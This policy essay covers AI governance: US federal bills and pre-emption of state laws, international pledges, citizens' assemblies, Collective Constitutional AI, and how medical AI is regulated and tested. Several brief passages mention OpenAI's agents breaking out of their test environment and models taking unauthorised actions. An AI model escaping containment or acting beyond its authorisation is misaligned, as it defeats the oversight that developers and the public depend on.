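In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on developing AI for three years but leave states free to regulate its use. The laws it would override include a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, according to a guide from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that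 the draft could also override the three states' laws on the most powerful models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for such models so far, but thought its broad pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

Courts would probably have to draw the line between development and use. A state that bans chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves is regulating how people use AI, but a developer may have to retrain its model to comply.

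In July, the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, the bill would create one national standard for transparency, audits and the reporting of catastrophic risks. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised its narrower pre-emption and strong audits in comments published by Capitol Releases. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the pre-emption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and noted that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. OpenAI's dismissals three months later made that omission look more serious.

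Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September. In early December, the United States still had no general federal law on AI. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, doubts that this will end the patchwork of state laws but thinks it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Most bills would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Axios reported in June, in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. A deal is possible because Democrats want duties on developers and many Republicans want to pre-empt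 state laws.

In a simple model of this division of power, a good bill has a 70% chance of passing each of three hurdles, the House, the Senate and the president, while a bad bill has a 30% chance at each. If the chances are independent, 34% of good bills and 3% of bad ones become law. With a single hurdle, the figures would be 70% and 30%. The extra hurdles stop nine tenths of the bad bills that would otherwise have passed, but they also stop about half the good ones. Real votes aren't independent, since one party may control all three hurdles, and the extra hurdles then stop fewer bills of both kinds.

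The Senate's 2025 vote is an example of the benefit, because it kept the House from imposing a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The drawback became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and no federal AI law specified whom the company had to tell or when it could resume training. States can fill part of that gap, but none can set terms for the whole country, let alone for developers and users abroad.

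### What international agreements bind anyone to do

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The news site The Next Web reported that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The promise isn't legally binding, and a company can skip outside testing by saying it wasn't appropriate.

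Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He can't make law, so his request doesn't oblige any government even to join the talks.

In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature. It binds the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It lets them choose how to deal with private companies, and it exempts national security. Schwab and colleagues note that no African country took part in negotiating it.

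## The view that the people affected should decide

Many people use AI models, or are affected by other people's use of them, under rules they had no part in making. The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise they are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. The principle would give the hospital patient and the pensioner who lost her savings to a scammer a say in these rules.

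### Who counts as affected

Before a group can vote, somebody has to decide who belongs to it, and the group can't vote on that because it doesn't exist yet. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the usual solutions, such as letting everyone in a territory vote, are rough substitutes for the all-affected principle, since neighbours usually affect one another's interests.

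The substitute works badly for a model that people use worldwide under one country's rules. Suppose the US government has to decide in which languages a developer must test its chatbot's safeguards. If it requires only English, Swahili speakers are clearly affected, because the chatbot may give dangerous advice in Swahili. The decision harms them much less if it requires Swahili too. If only the people harmed by the actual decision could vote, nobody could list the voters until after the vote, but the result would depend on who was on the list. Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since almost anything could come up for decision, almost everyone in the world would then have a claim to vote on almost everything.

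*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts that this wide reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then can't draw the boundaries people wanted it to. It also questions whether votes based on interests should be equal. A nurse in Nairobi who relies on the chatbot all day has more at stake than a retired man in Ohio who has never opened it. But there is no agreed way to measure stakes, and the developer would probably say it had the most at stake.

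Goodin knew that a world electorate was a distant prospect, so he considered alternatives. A country could limit what it does to outsiders, or compensate them for the harm it causes. For the chatbot, this might mean safeguards that work in every language the developer sells in, or a right for someone in Nairobi to sue in California. Either would give the people who decide a reason to consider her interests, though she would still have no say in the decision.

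The people affected by the hospital's infection alert all live nearby, but they are hard to assemble. Most of the 1,000 patients will have left within weeks, some are too ill to take part, and next month's patients don't know yet that they will be patients. Goodin's broad interpretation of who is affected is useful here, because anyone living near the hospital might need it one day. While they are healthy, they don't know whether the alert would miss their infection or give a false alarm. The hospital could therefore ask a sample of local residents, along with a few people who have survived such an infection, to weigh missed infections against false alarms.

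Daly suggests a cheaper process for public bodies. Before signing an AI contract, an agency or school board would publish a plain account of what data the system needs and who can suspend it. The people affected would have time to question the terms, and the agency would then have to say which of their concerns had changed the agreement. This would probably catch some bad contracts, but it relies on people having the time and confidence to object, which very ill patients often lack.

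### The argument for guardians

Plato thought that governing takes knowledge most people lack, and that those who have it should rule. The American political scientist Robert Dahl called this *guardianship* and argued against it in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and in a lecture in Chile the same year, published as *Las armas nucleares* (1985). He picked a subject that favors the case for guardianship, because few decisions are as complex as those about nuclear weapons and none could kill more people.

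A true guardian would need to understand what is right as well as what works, and would have to want the public good more than her own. Dahl found no reason to think that the officials who made nuclear policy had any special moral understanding. They had to judge, for example, whether to destroy an enemy's cities after the enemy had destroyed their own. No one learns the answer by spending a career on missiles, and he suspected that such a career might even dull a person's moral sense.

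He accepted that experts know more facts, but thought their judgement was less reliable than it looked. The United States put several warheads on each of its missiles, the Soviet Union did the same, and arms control became harder, as many critics had predicted using little more than common sense. By 1985, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads.

Expertise also has limits when a decision involves risk. Dahl describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people choose between two government programmes to fight a flu that will otherwise kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. Most people choose the certain 200, but when the same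 options are described in numbers of deaths, most choose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as anyone else.

The case for guardians therefore depends on treating greater factual knowledge as a right to choose for others. An evaluator at METR can estimate far better than a randomly chosen voter how often a model will take unauthorised actions, but the acceptable rate depends on what people are willing to risk and for what benefit.

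Dahl's argument has limits as a guide to AI. He distinguished between authority that people delegate, which they can take back, and authority that they surrender for good. Most people who want experts to govern AI mean a regulator that a legislature can overrule. That is delegation, which Dahl did not oppose in principle. He also valued self-government because people learn from their mistakes. That applies to a hospital threshold but hardly to a disaster from which nobody recovers, although he would have replied that undemocratic leaders had made the worst blunders of his century. The flu experiment also poses a problem for supporters of democracy, because if the wording of a question can reverse the answer, whoever writes the question has considerable power over the public's decision.

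### How a citizens' assembly works

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the wider population, who study a public question and recommend what to do. Choosing by lot, or *sortition*, means nobody can campaign for a seat or buy one. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* adds that sortition lets people take turns holding the responsibility, since not everyone can take part in every decision.

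The members first hear from and question experts, ideally ones who disagree with each other. They then deliberate in small groups, with a facilitator who keeps a few confident members from dominating. Finally, the whole assembly votes on the wording of its recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* treats acting on the results as a separate stage. For the advice to matter, the body that asked for it should promise beforehand to adopt each recommendation or give reasons for refusing.

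A *deliberative poll* puts more weight on measuring opinion. The organisers ask participants the same questions before and after they deliberate, and compare the answers with those of people who didn't take part. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab did this in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed proposals from Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers.

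*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that an assembly of ordinary people can set norms for safety and responsibility, but shouldn't have to diagnose a technical failure, because that takes specialist knowledge and the details might be dangerous to share. For example, an assembly could decide how long a developer should stop training after its agents escape, but specialists would have to work out how the agents got out.

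### The public writes a constitution for a model

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit, let members of the public write a model's rules. They used a training method called *Constitutional AI*, in which the developer writes a list of principles, called the constitution. An AI model compares pairs of answers against a principle, and training favours the better answer. Anthropic's staff had chosen the principles for its commercial models.

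In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements but can't reply to them. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

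To choose among these, software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other. If 99% of one group and 60% of the other agreed, the score was 0.99 × 0.60, or about 0.59. If the first group was twice as large as the second, 86% of all participants would have agreed, but the statement would still have missed the cut-off of about 0.72. The scoring therefore stops a large group from simply outvoting a smaller one, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is broadly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring doesn't protect a minority whose members are scattered across both groups, as disabled people may well be.

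The researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for training. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They had set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities.

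Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories of a standard test of social bias. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and language, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other declined to answer.

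The public's model also gave answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, from the very conservative to the very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the result makes sense, because people of any political view can want a chatbot to stay out of politics, a preference that a developer would have missed by training its model to copy the public's opinions.

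The experiment left the hardest choices to the model. Participants could ask for answers that were both helpful and safe without deciding how much help to give up for more safety, and the researchers didn't rank the principles. They also had no direct test of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. The researchers also used their own discretion to remove the statement "The AI should report illegal activity", because their model had no means of reporting anything. An AI agent with access to email could now do so, and the public might well want a say in whether it should.

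In 2024, Anthropic said in its documentation for Claude 3 that the exercise had led it to add a principle on disability rights to the model's constitution. The company chose which principle to adopt and had not promised to adopt any.

### A Swiss assembly on AI

In November 2025, the AI centre of EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and the organisers sent each one a questionnaire and an invitation to attend for four days.

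| Stage | People | With higher education | Placing themselves towards the far right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Willing and available | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

The organisers corrected for some of these differences with a weighted lottery. Of the 177 volunteers, about 87 had higher education and 90 didn't. The final group had 15 people with higher education and 25 without. If education had been the only criterion, the organisers could have aimed for this mix by giving each volunteer with higher education a 17% chance of selection (15 ÷ 87) and everyone else a 28% chance (25 ÷ 90). But they balanced age, sex, education and politics together, and drew replacements when people dropped out.

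A lottery can't correct for unmeasured differences between volunteers and other people. Only about 2.5% of the people who received a letter volunteered, and someone who will give up two weekends to discuss AI is probably unusual in other ways. The report describes the members as strongly engaged in civic life, and they may have voted more regularly than most people.

The participants spent the first weekend learning about AI, questioning experts and agreeing on the main issues, and the second drafting proposals. Their final 20 proposals included a new federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. On average, they viewed AI more favourably after the four days than when they arrived.

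The final report, published in February 2026, offers the proposals as a "working basis" for academic and political discussion. The organisers said they would publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into future debates. Two members of the national parliament had spoken to the assembly, but the report doesn't mention any public body that had agreed to reply to the proposals. The assembly may still influence policy, but a minister who dislikes the levy can ignore it without giving a reason.

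### Small numbers, sponsors and advice that binds nobody

Forty people are too few to include everyone who might have something important to say. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a simple random draw of 40 people has a 45% chance of including none of its members (0.98⁴⁰). Organisers can reserve places for such a group, but only if they have thought of it. Larger exercises usually involve less deliberation. A French online consultation, *Dialogue national IA* (2025), attracted 33,922 participants, who cast 102,236 votes, about three each. Many probably spent a few minutes on a question that the Swiss participants discussed for four days.

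Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI could ease this trade-off by grouping and summarising what very large numbers of people say. That seems promising for finding arguments that a group of 40 would miss. But participants would depend on software to summarise their views fairly, and a developer with an interest in the outcome might have built it. A small assembly is better suited to finding out what people would accept once they understand the choice than to estimating public opinion. For most purposes it doesn't need a precise estimate, since a survey can provide a better one.

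The influence of sponsors is a more serious problem. EPFL's AI centre organised, hosted and partly funded the Swiss assembly, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk. One of the assembly's 20 proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. Members may have wanted the money spent that way anyway, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But the rating shows only that they felt fairly treated, since they couldn't easily have noticed an argument that nobody presented to them.

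Companies have run assemblies of their own. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft and several other firms worked with the Stanford lab to bring together 503 people in India and the United States to discuss AI agents. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. A participant who thought companies were releasing agents too soon would have had to raise the subject herself. In a statement published by Stanford FSI, a Meta vice president said the forum would help companies develop products that are "responsive to public opinion", a purpose that a good focus group could also serve.

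Organisers can do a lot to reduce this problem by having critics and supporters approve the briefing together and letting members call their own witnesses and change the questions. They can also present each choice in more than one wording, because the flu experiment found that wording can change what people choose. If a sponsor refused all of these measures, people would have reason to doubt its motives.

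Citizens' assemblies have sometimes led to changes in the law. *How to Make AI*, by the advocacy group One Project, credits Ireland's assemblies with ending long deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion. In both cases, politicians then held a referendum, which gave the whole electorate the final say. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first report on the subject, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. In June 2026, the committee's vice chair was still asking the government to set one up, in *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from Fine Gael, a governing party.

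One Project wants assemblies to have binding authority. According to Democracy Without Borders, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the appointed members with one. Such power would make an assembly's advice hard to ignore, but it would create a new problem of legitimacy, because the members would be chosen by lottery and could not be voted out. Requiring the sponsor to respond publicly to the assembly seems a better compromise for most decisions, because someone whom voters or courts can hold responsible still makes the final choice.

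In October 2026, Austin proposed that AI governance must at least be "representative, transparent, and accountable", and urged companies to act on their stated support for democratic decisions. The Swiss assembly was fairly representative and transparent, since it resembled the population in the ways the organisers measured and they published how they had chosen its members. It was much less accountable, because no official had to respond. The public constitution has the same weakness. Anthropic shared the data and method, but participants had no way to object if the company ignored their principles.

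Accountability is harder still across borders. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a global assembly independent of both developers and governments. They think developers and governments would all prefer to slow down together, but race because each doubts the others will slow down. Evaluators can't remove that doubt if the developers engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang hope an assembly drawn from all over the world could be a witness that every side believes.

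It might be, but the members would still need evaluators to tell them what was happening inside each company, and METR's experience shows how much a developer can withhold. A government that distrusts a foreign laboratory may also distrust an assembly that foreigners pay for. Such an assembly would also take time to organise. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues for worldwide deliberation in person, but concedes that there may not be enough time left for it. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly for Britain. That would at least avoid having to set up a new body for every question.

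## Health care: whether approval before sale is enough

Medicine is a good test of the view that each sector's regulators can handle AI, because medical regulators already check many products before companies may sell them. But these checks may not cover what happens after sale, and much medical AI never goes through them.

### How an AI product reaches American patients

Under US law, software is a medical device if its developer intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. An app that counts steps isn't a medical device, but it becomes one if the developer sells it as a way to detect heart failure.

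An FDA bulletin lists three routes to market. For *510(k) clearance*, the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The *De Novo* route is for new kinds of product with low or moderate risk. High-risk products need *premarket approval*, which requires the developer to show directly that the device is safe and effective. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found in July 2025 that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the agency's list, or 96%, had come through 510(k) clearance.

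By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614 devices, none of which used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. About three quarters are for radiology (IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026)).

Comparing a new product with an earlier one spares developers from repeating old work, but small losses can add up. Suppose a scan reader finds 90% of tumours, and the FDA accepts a successor that is up to 2 percentage points worse. If each successor is compared only with the one before it, the fifth could find only 80%. Competition should discourage this decline because hospitals want better readers, but the comparison alone doesn't prevent it.

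Clearance also requires little evidence about patients' health. Abulibdeh and Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and three to a study of outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. The other devices may still work, and some, such as software that measures an artery on a scan, hardly need a trial of whether patients live longer. But a hospital can't infer from clearance alone that a device will improve its patients' health.

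Developers often want to improve a product after sale, but a significant change normally needs a new application to the FDA. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, a developer can ask the FDA to authorise updates in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests that each must pass and the risks. For example, a developer might plan to retrain its tumour-detection software on images from a new scanner, and commit to releasing the update only if the software still finds at least 90% of tumours in a fixed set of scans. This works for narrow tools, but if a product runs on a general-purpose model, the developer can't list in advance everything that will change when it swaps in a new model.

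### Which decision support escapes review

*Clinical decision support* is software that helps clinicians decide what to do. In 2016, Congress excluded some of it from the definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To avoid review, software must meet four criteria: it must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, it must work from ordinary medical information, it must advise a health professional without replacing her judgement, and it must let her check the reasons for the advice. Guidance that the FDA (2026) reissued in late January gives dozens of examples.

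| What the software does | Does the FDA treat it as a device to review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finds suspicious areas on a scan | Yes | It analyses an image |
| Alerts a nurse to possible sepsis | Yes | It gives a specific alarm, and time is short |
| Suggests an antibiotic to a doctor from symptoms and history | No, if the doctor can check the reasons | It supports her judgement |
| Estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | No, on the same condition | The same |
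| Estimates the risk of heart trouble in the next 24 hours | Yes | Time is short |
| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient | Yes | The user isn't a health professional |

Time matters because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry can't weigh the other evidence.

Until January 2026, the FDA required exempt software to offer several options. Critics thought this forced developers to invent alternatives where clinical guidelines supported a single best course, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

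Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation, because most of the old policy remains. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off agency that lets more products go on sale without review. The second reading seems closer to the practical effect, since developers make the first judgment about whether their product is exempt, and the FDA may never look at it.

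The exemption also depends on the doctor actually checking. Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, an American nonprofit that studies medical product safety, doubts that a nominal human review gives much protection. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports his example of a clinician who glances at an X-ray after the AI has interpreted it. A hospital record that she looked doesn't show how often she would catch a serious mistake.

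### Two layers of law in Europe

The European Union has no comparable exemption. Its device rules generally require software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment to have an outside assessment by a *notified body*, usually a private company that a government has authorised and the developer pays. The antibiotic adviser in the table would therefore need an assessor's approval to go on sale in the EU but not in the United States.

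The AI Act adds a second set of rules, because AI in a device that a notified body must assess also counts as high-risk. From August 2028, the developer and the hospital will have much the same duties as the seller of a credit-scoring tool and the bank that uses it. Device law already places some of these duties on the developer but few on the hospital, so the hospital's duty to oversee the system may be the most useful addition. The drawback is that the two sets of rules overlap, even if one notified body can check both. In December 2025, the Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the AI Act, much as the Digital Omnibus later did for machinery.

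### What the Swedish mammography trial settles

Sweden has produced some of the best evidence on any medical AI. Two radiologists normally read every Swedish screening mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that standard or to screening with AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

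The main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The radiologists could have caught some of these. The table also includes the numbers of cancers and readings that Hernström and colleagues had published from the same trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
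| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had decided beforehand to consider AI no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. The trial is good evidence that AI can replace most second readings in a programme like Sweden's without many more missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

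The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is significant but easy to misread. The share is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which come to light before the next screening. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have become interval cancers, there should have been about 76 fewer. Chance may explain part of the gap, but many of the extra cancers would probably have come to light after the next screening, or never. Early detection may save lives when a cancer would have come to light later, but it leads to unnecessary treatment when the cancer never would have. Researchers would need to follow the women for longer to tell how many of each there were.

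Health systems still have to decide what to do with the time they save. The AI group needed about 48,000 fewer readings. If each reading takes a minute, which is only a guess, that saves about 800 hours. A health service could use that time to see women with symptoms sooner or to screen more often, or it could employ fewer radiologists. It must also choose the risk score at which a scan gets a second reader, a trade-off much like setting the threshold for a hospital's infection alert. American hospitals can't assume the same benefit, because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram there and there is no second reading to cut.

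### What outsiders found in a sepsis alert

Hundreds of American hospitals had the sepsis alert from Epic, the hospital software company, before outsiders published a large test of it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published that test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, under the title *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

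Researchers compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, developed in 2,552 stays. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843, or 12%, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 cases. When one patient with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83% on this measure.

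Even the correct alerts added little, because doctors had already spotted most of those patients. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients hadn't received antibiotics in time, so the alert could have been useful to doctors for roughly one in 38 of all flagged patients.

Epic objected to the study, saying that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022 it overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The FDA now lists sepsis alarms among the functions it regulates. But a reviewer who saw only Epic's own results might still have cleared the original model, so review before sale would have helped mainly if the FDA had asked for a test at hospitals that had not helped build it.

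### What testing in use can catch

A tool's alarms can become less reliable at a new hospital even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model detects 80% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. In a hospital where only 20 do, it raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. The share of correct alarms falls from 47% to 14%, and nurses at the second hospital will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

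Patients also change over time. In a later study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the daily number of Epic's sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Nobody testing the model in 2018 could have included Covid-19 patients.

Using AI may also change how well doctors work without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of colonoscopies. A few months after its introduction, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the drop, but testing the software before sale couldn't have detected it.

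The FDA is starting to collect this kind of evidence. On December 3, ECRI (2026) announced a contract with the agency to monitor AI devices in real use. Hospitals that join will supply 12 months of data, and ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory and publish results on a public dashboard, according to the Taiwanese report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026).

Pooling the data matters because a single hospital sees too few cases to detect a decline quickly. To tell whether a drop in detection from 80% to 70% is more than chance, a hospital needs roughly 300 cases of the disease before the change and 300 after it. At ten cases a month, one hospital would take two and a half years to collect the second 300, while thirty such hospitals together would take a month. But somebody still has to search the records for patients the model missed, and the hospitals that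 volunteer for this are probably the ones that already monitor their tools most carefully.

Detecting a fault also does little good if nobody is allowed to act on it. In November, Schabacker asked hospital buyers, "Who has the authority?" A doctor may be able to override one alert, and the FDA can order a recall, but a recall usually takes far longer than a night shift. Hospitals also need someone who can suspend a tool across a ward and someone who decides when it is safe to switch it back on.

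### Insurers' algorithms

Device regulators don't approve the software insurers use to decide what they will pay for, because deciding on payment doesn't count as diagnosis or treatment. A payment decision can still affect a patient in much the same way as a treatment decision, since a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a rehabilitation clinic may have to go home.

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine claims. The same year, families suing UnitedHealth alleged that 90% of the denials resulting from its algorithm were reversed on appeal. The company denied using the tool to make coverage decisions.

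The 90% figure, even if correct, can't be the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. KFF, a health research organisation, has broader data on private Medicare plans, though the data cover decisions made with and without AI. In 2023, those plans denied 3.2 million requests for approval. Patients or doctors appealed against 11.7% of the denials and won, at least in part, in 81.7% of those appeals, or at least 300,000 cases. About 2.8 million denials were never appealed, so the data don't show how many of those were wrong.

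Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed clinician, not AI alone, decide whether to deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed related laws later that year. These laws rule out fully automatic denials, but a clinician who spends 1.2 seconds on a file might satisfy some of them. The public would learn more if insurers had to publish denial and reversal rates for each tool. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and those plans cover about two thirds of Americans with insurance through work.

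The federal government now also uses AI in health care itself. Since January 2026, Medicare, the public insurance for older people, has had companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments in six states. A clinician must confirm each denial, but the companies earn a share of the money they save, which gives them a reason to deny more requests.

### Chatbots that give medical advice

The FDA treats software that gives patients recommendations about a disease as a medical device only if the developer intends it for that use. OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026 and said it wasn't meant for diagnosis or treatment, but people ask chatbots about their symptoms anyway. The device rules can therefore cover an insulin calculator with a few thousand users but not a chatbot that far more patients use.

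Testing the model alone would also miss much of the risk. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and randomly assigned most of them a chatbot to help. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Chatbot users often left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but a regulator would need to test them with real users to find out.

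In August, the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), on a health technology blog, describes the government as already letting such products reach patients first, with proof of safety to come later. This approach could work for a tool whose mistakes a doctor will see, but it is riskier for one that people use alone.

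### AI therapy and the state laws

States have moved faster on therapy. Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though therapists may use it for administrative work. Nevada bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and restricts what companies can do with users' data. California requires developers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

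The evidence supports some restriction, though not clearly a ban. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore and colleagues tested chatbots on situations such as delusions and suicidal thinking. When a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York, some chatbots listed them. Heinz and colleagues found benefits in the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot, which involved 210 adults (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025). After four weeks, symptoms among users diagnosed with depression had fallen by an average of 51%, considerably more than in the comparison group. But the comparison group was on a waiting list and got no treatment, and staff monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in when needed.

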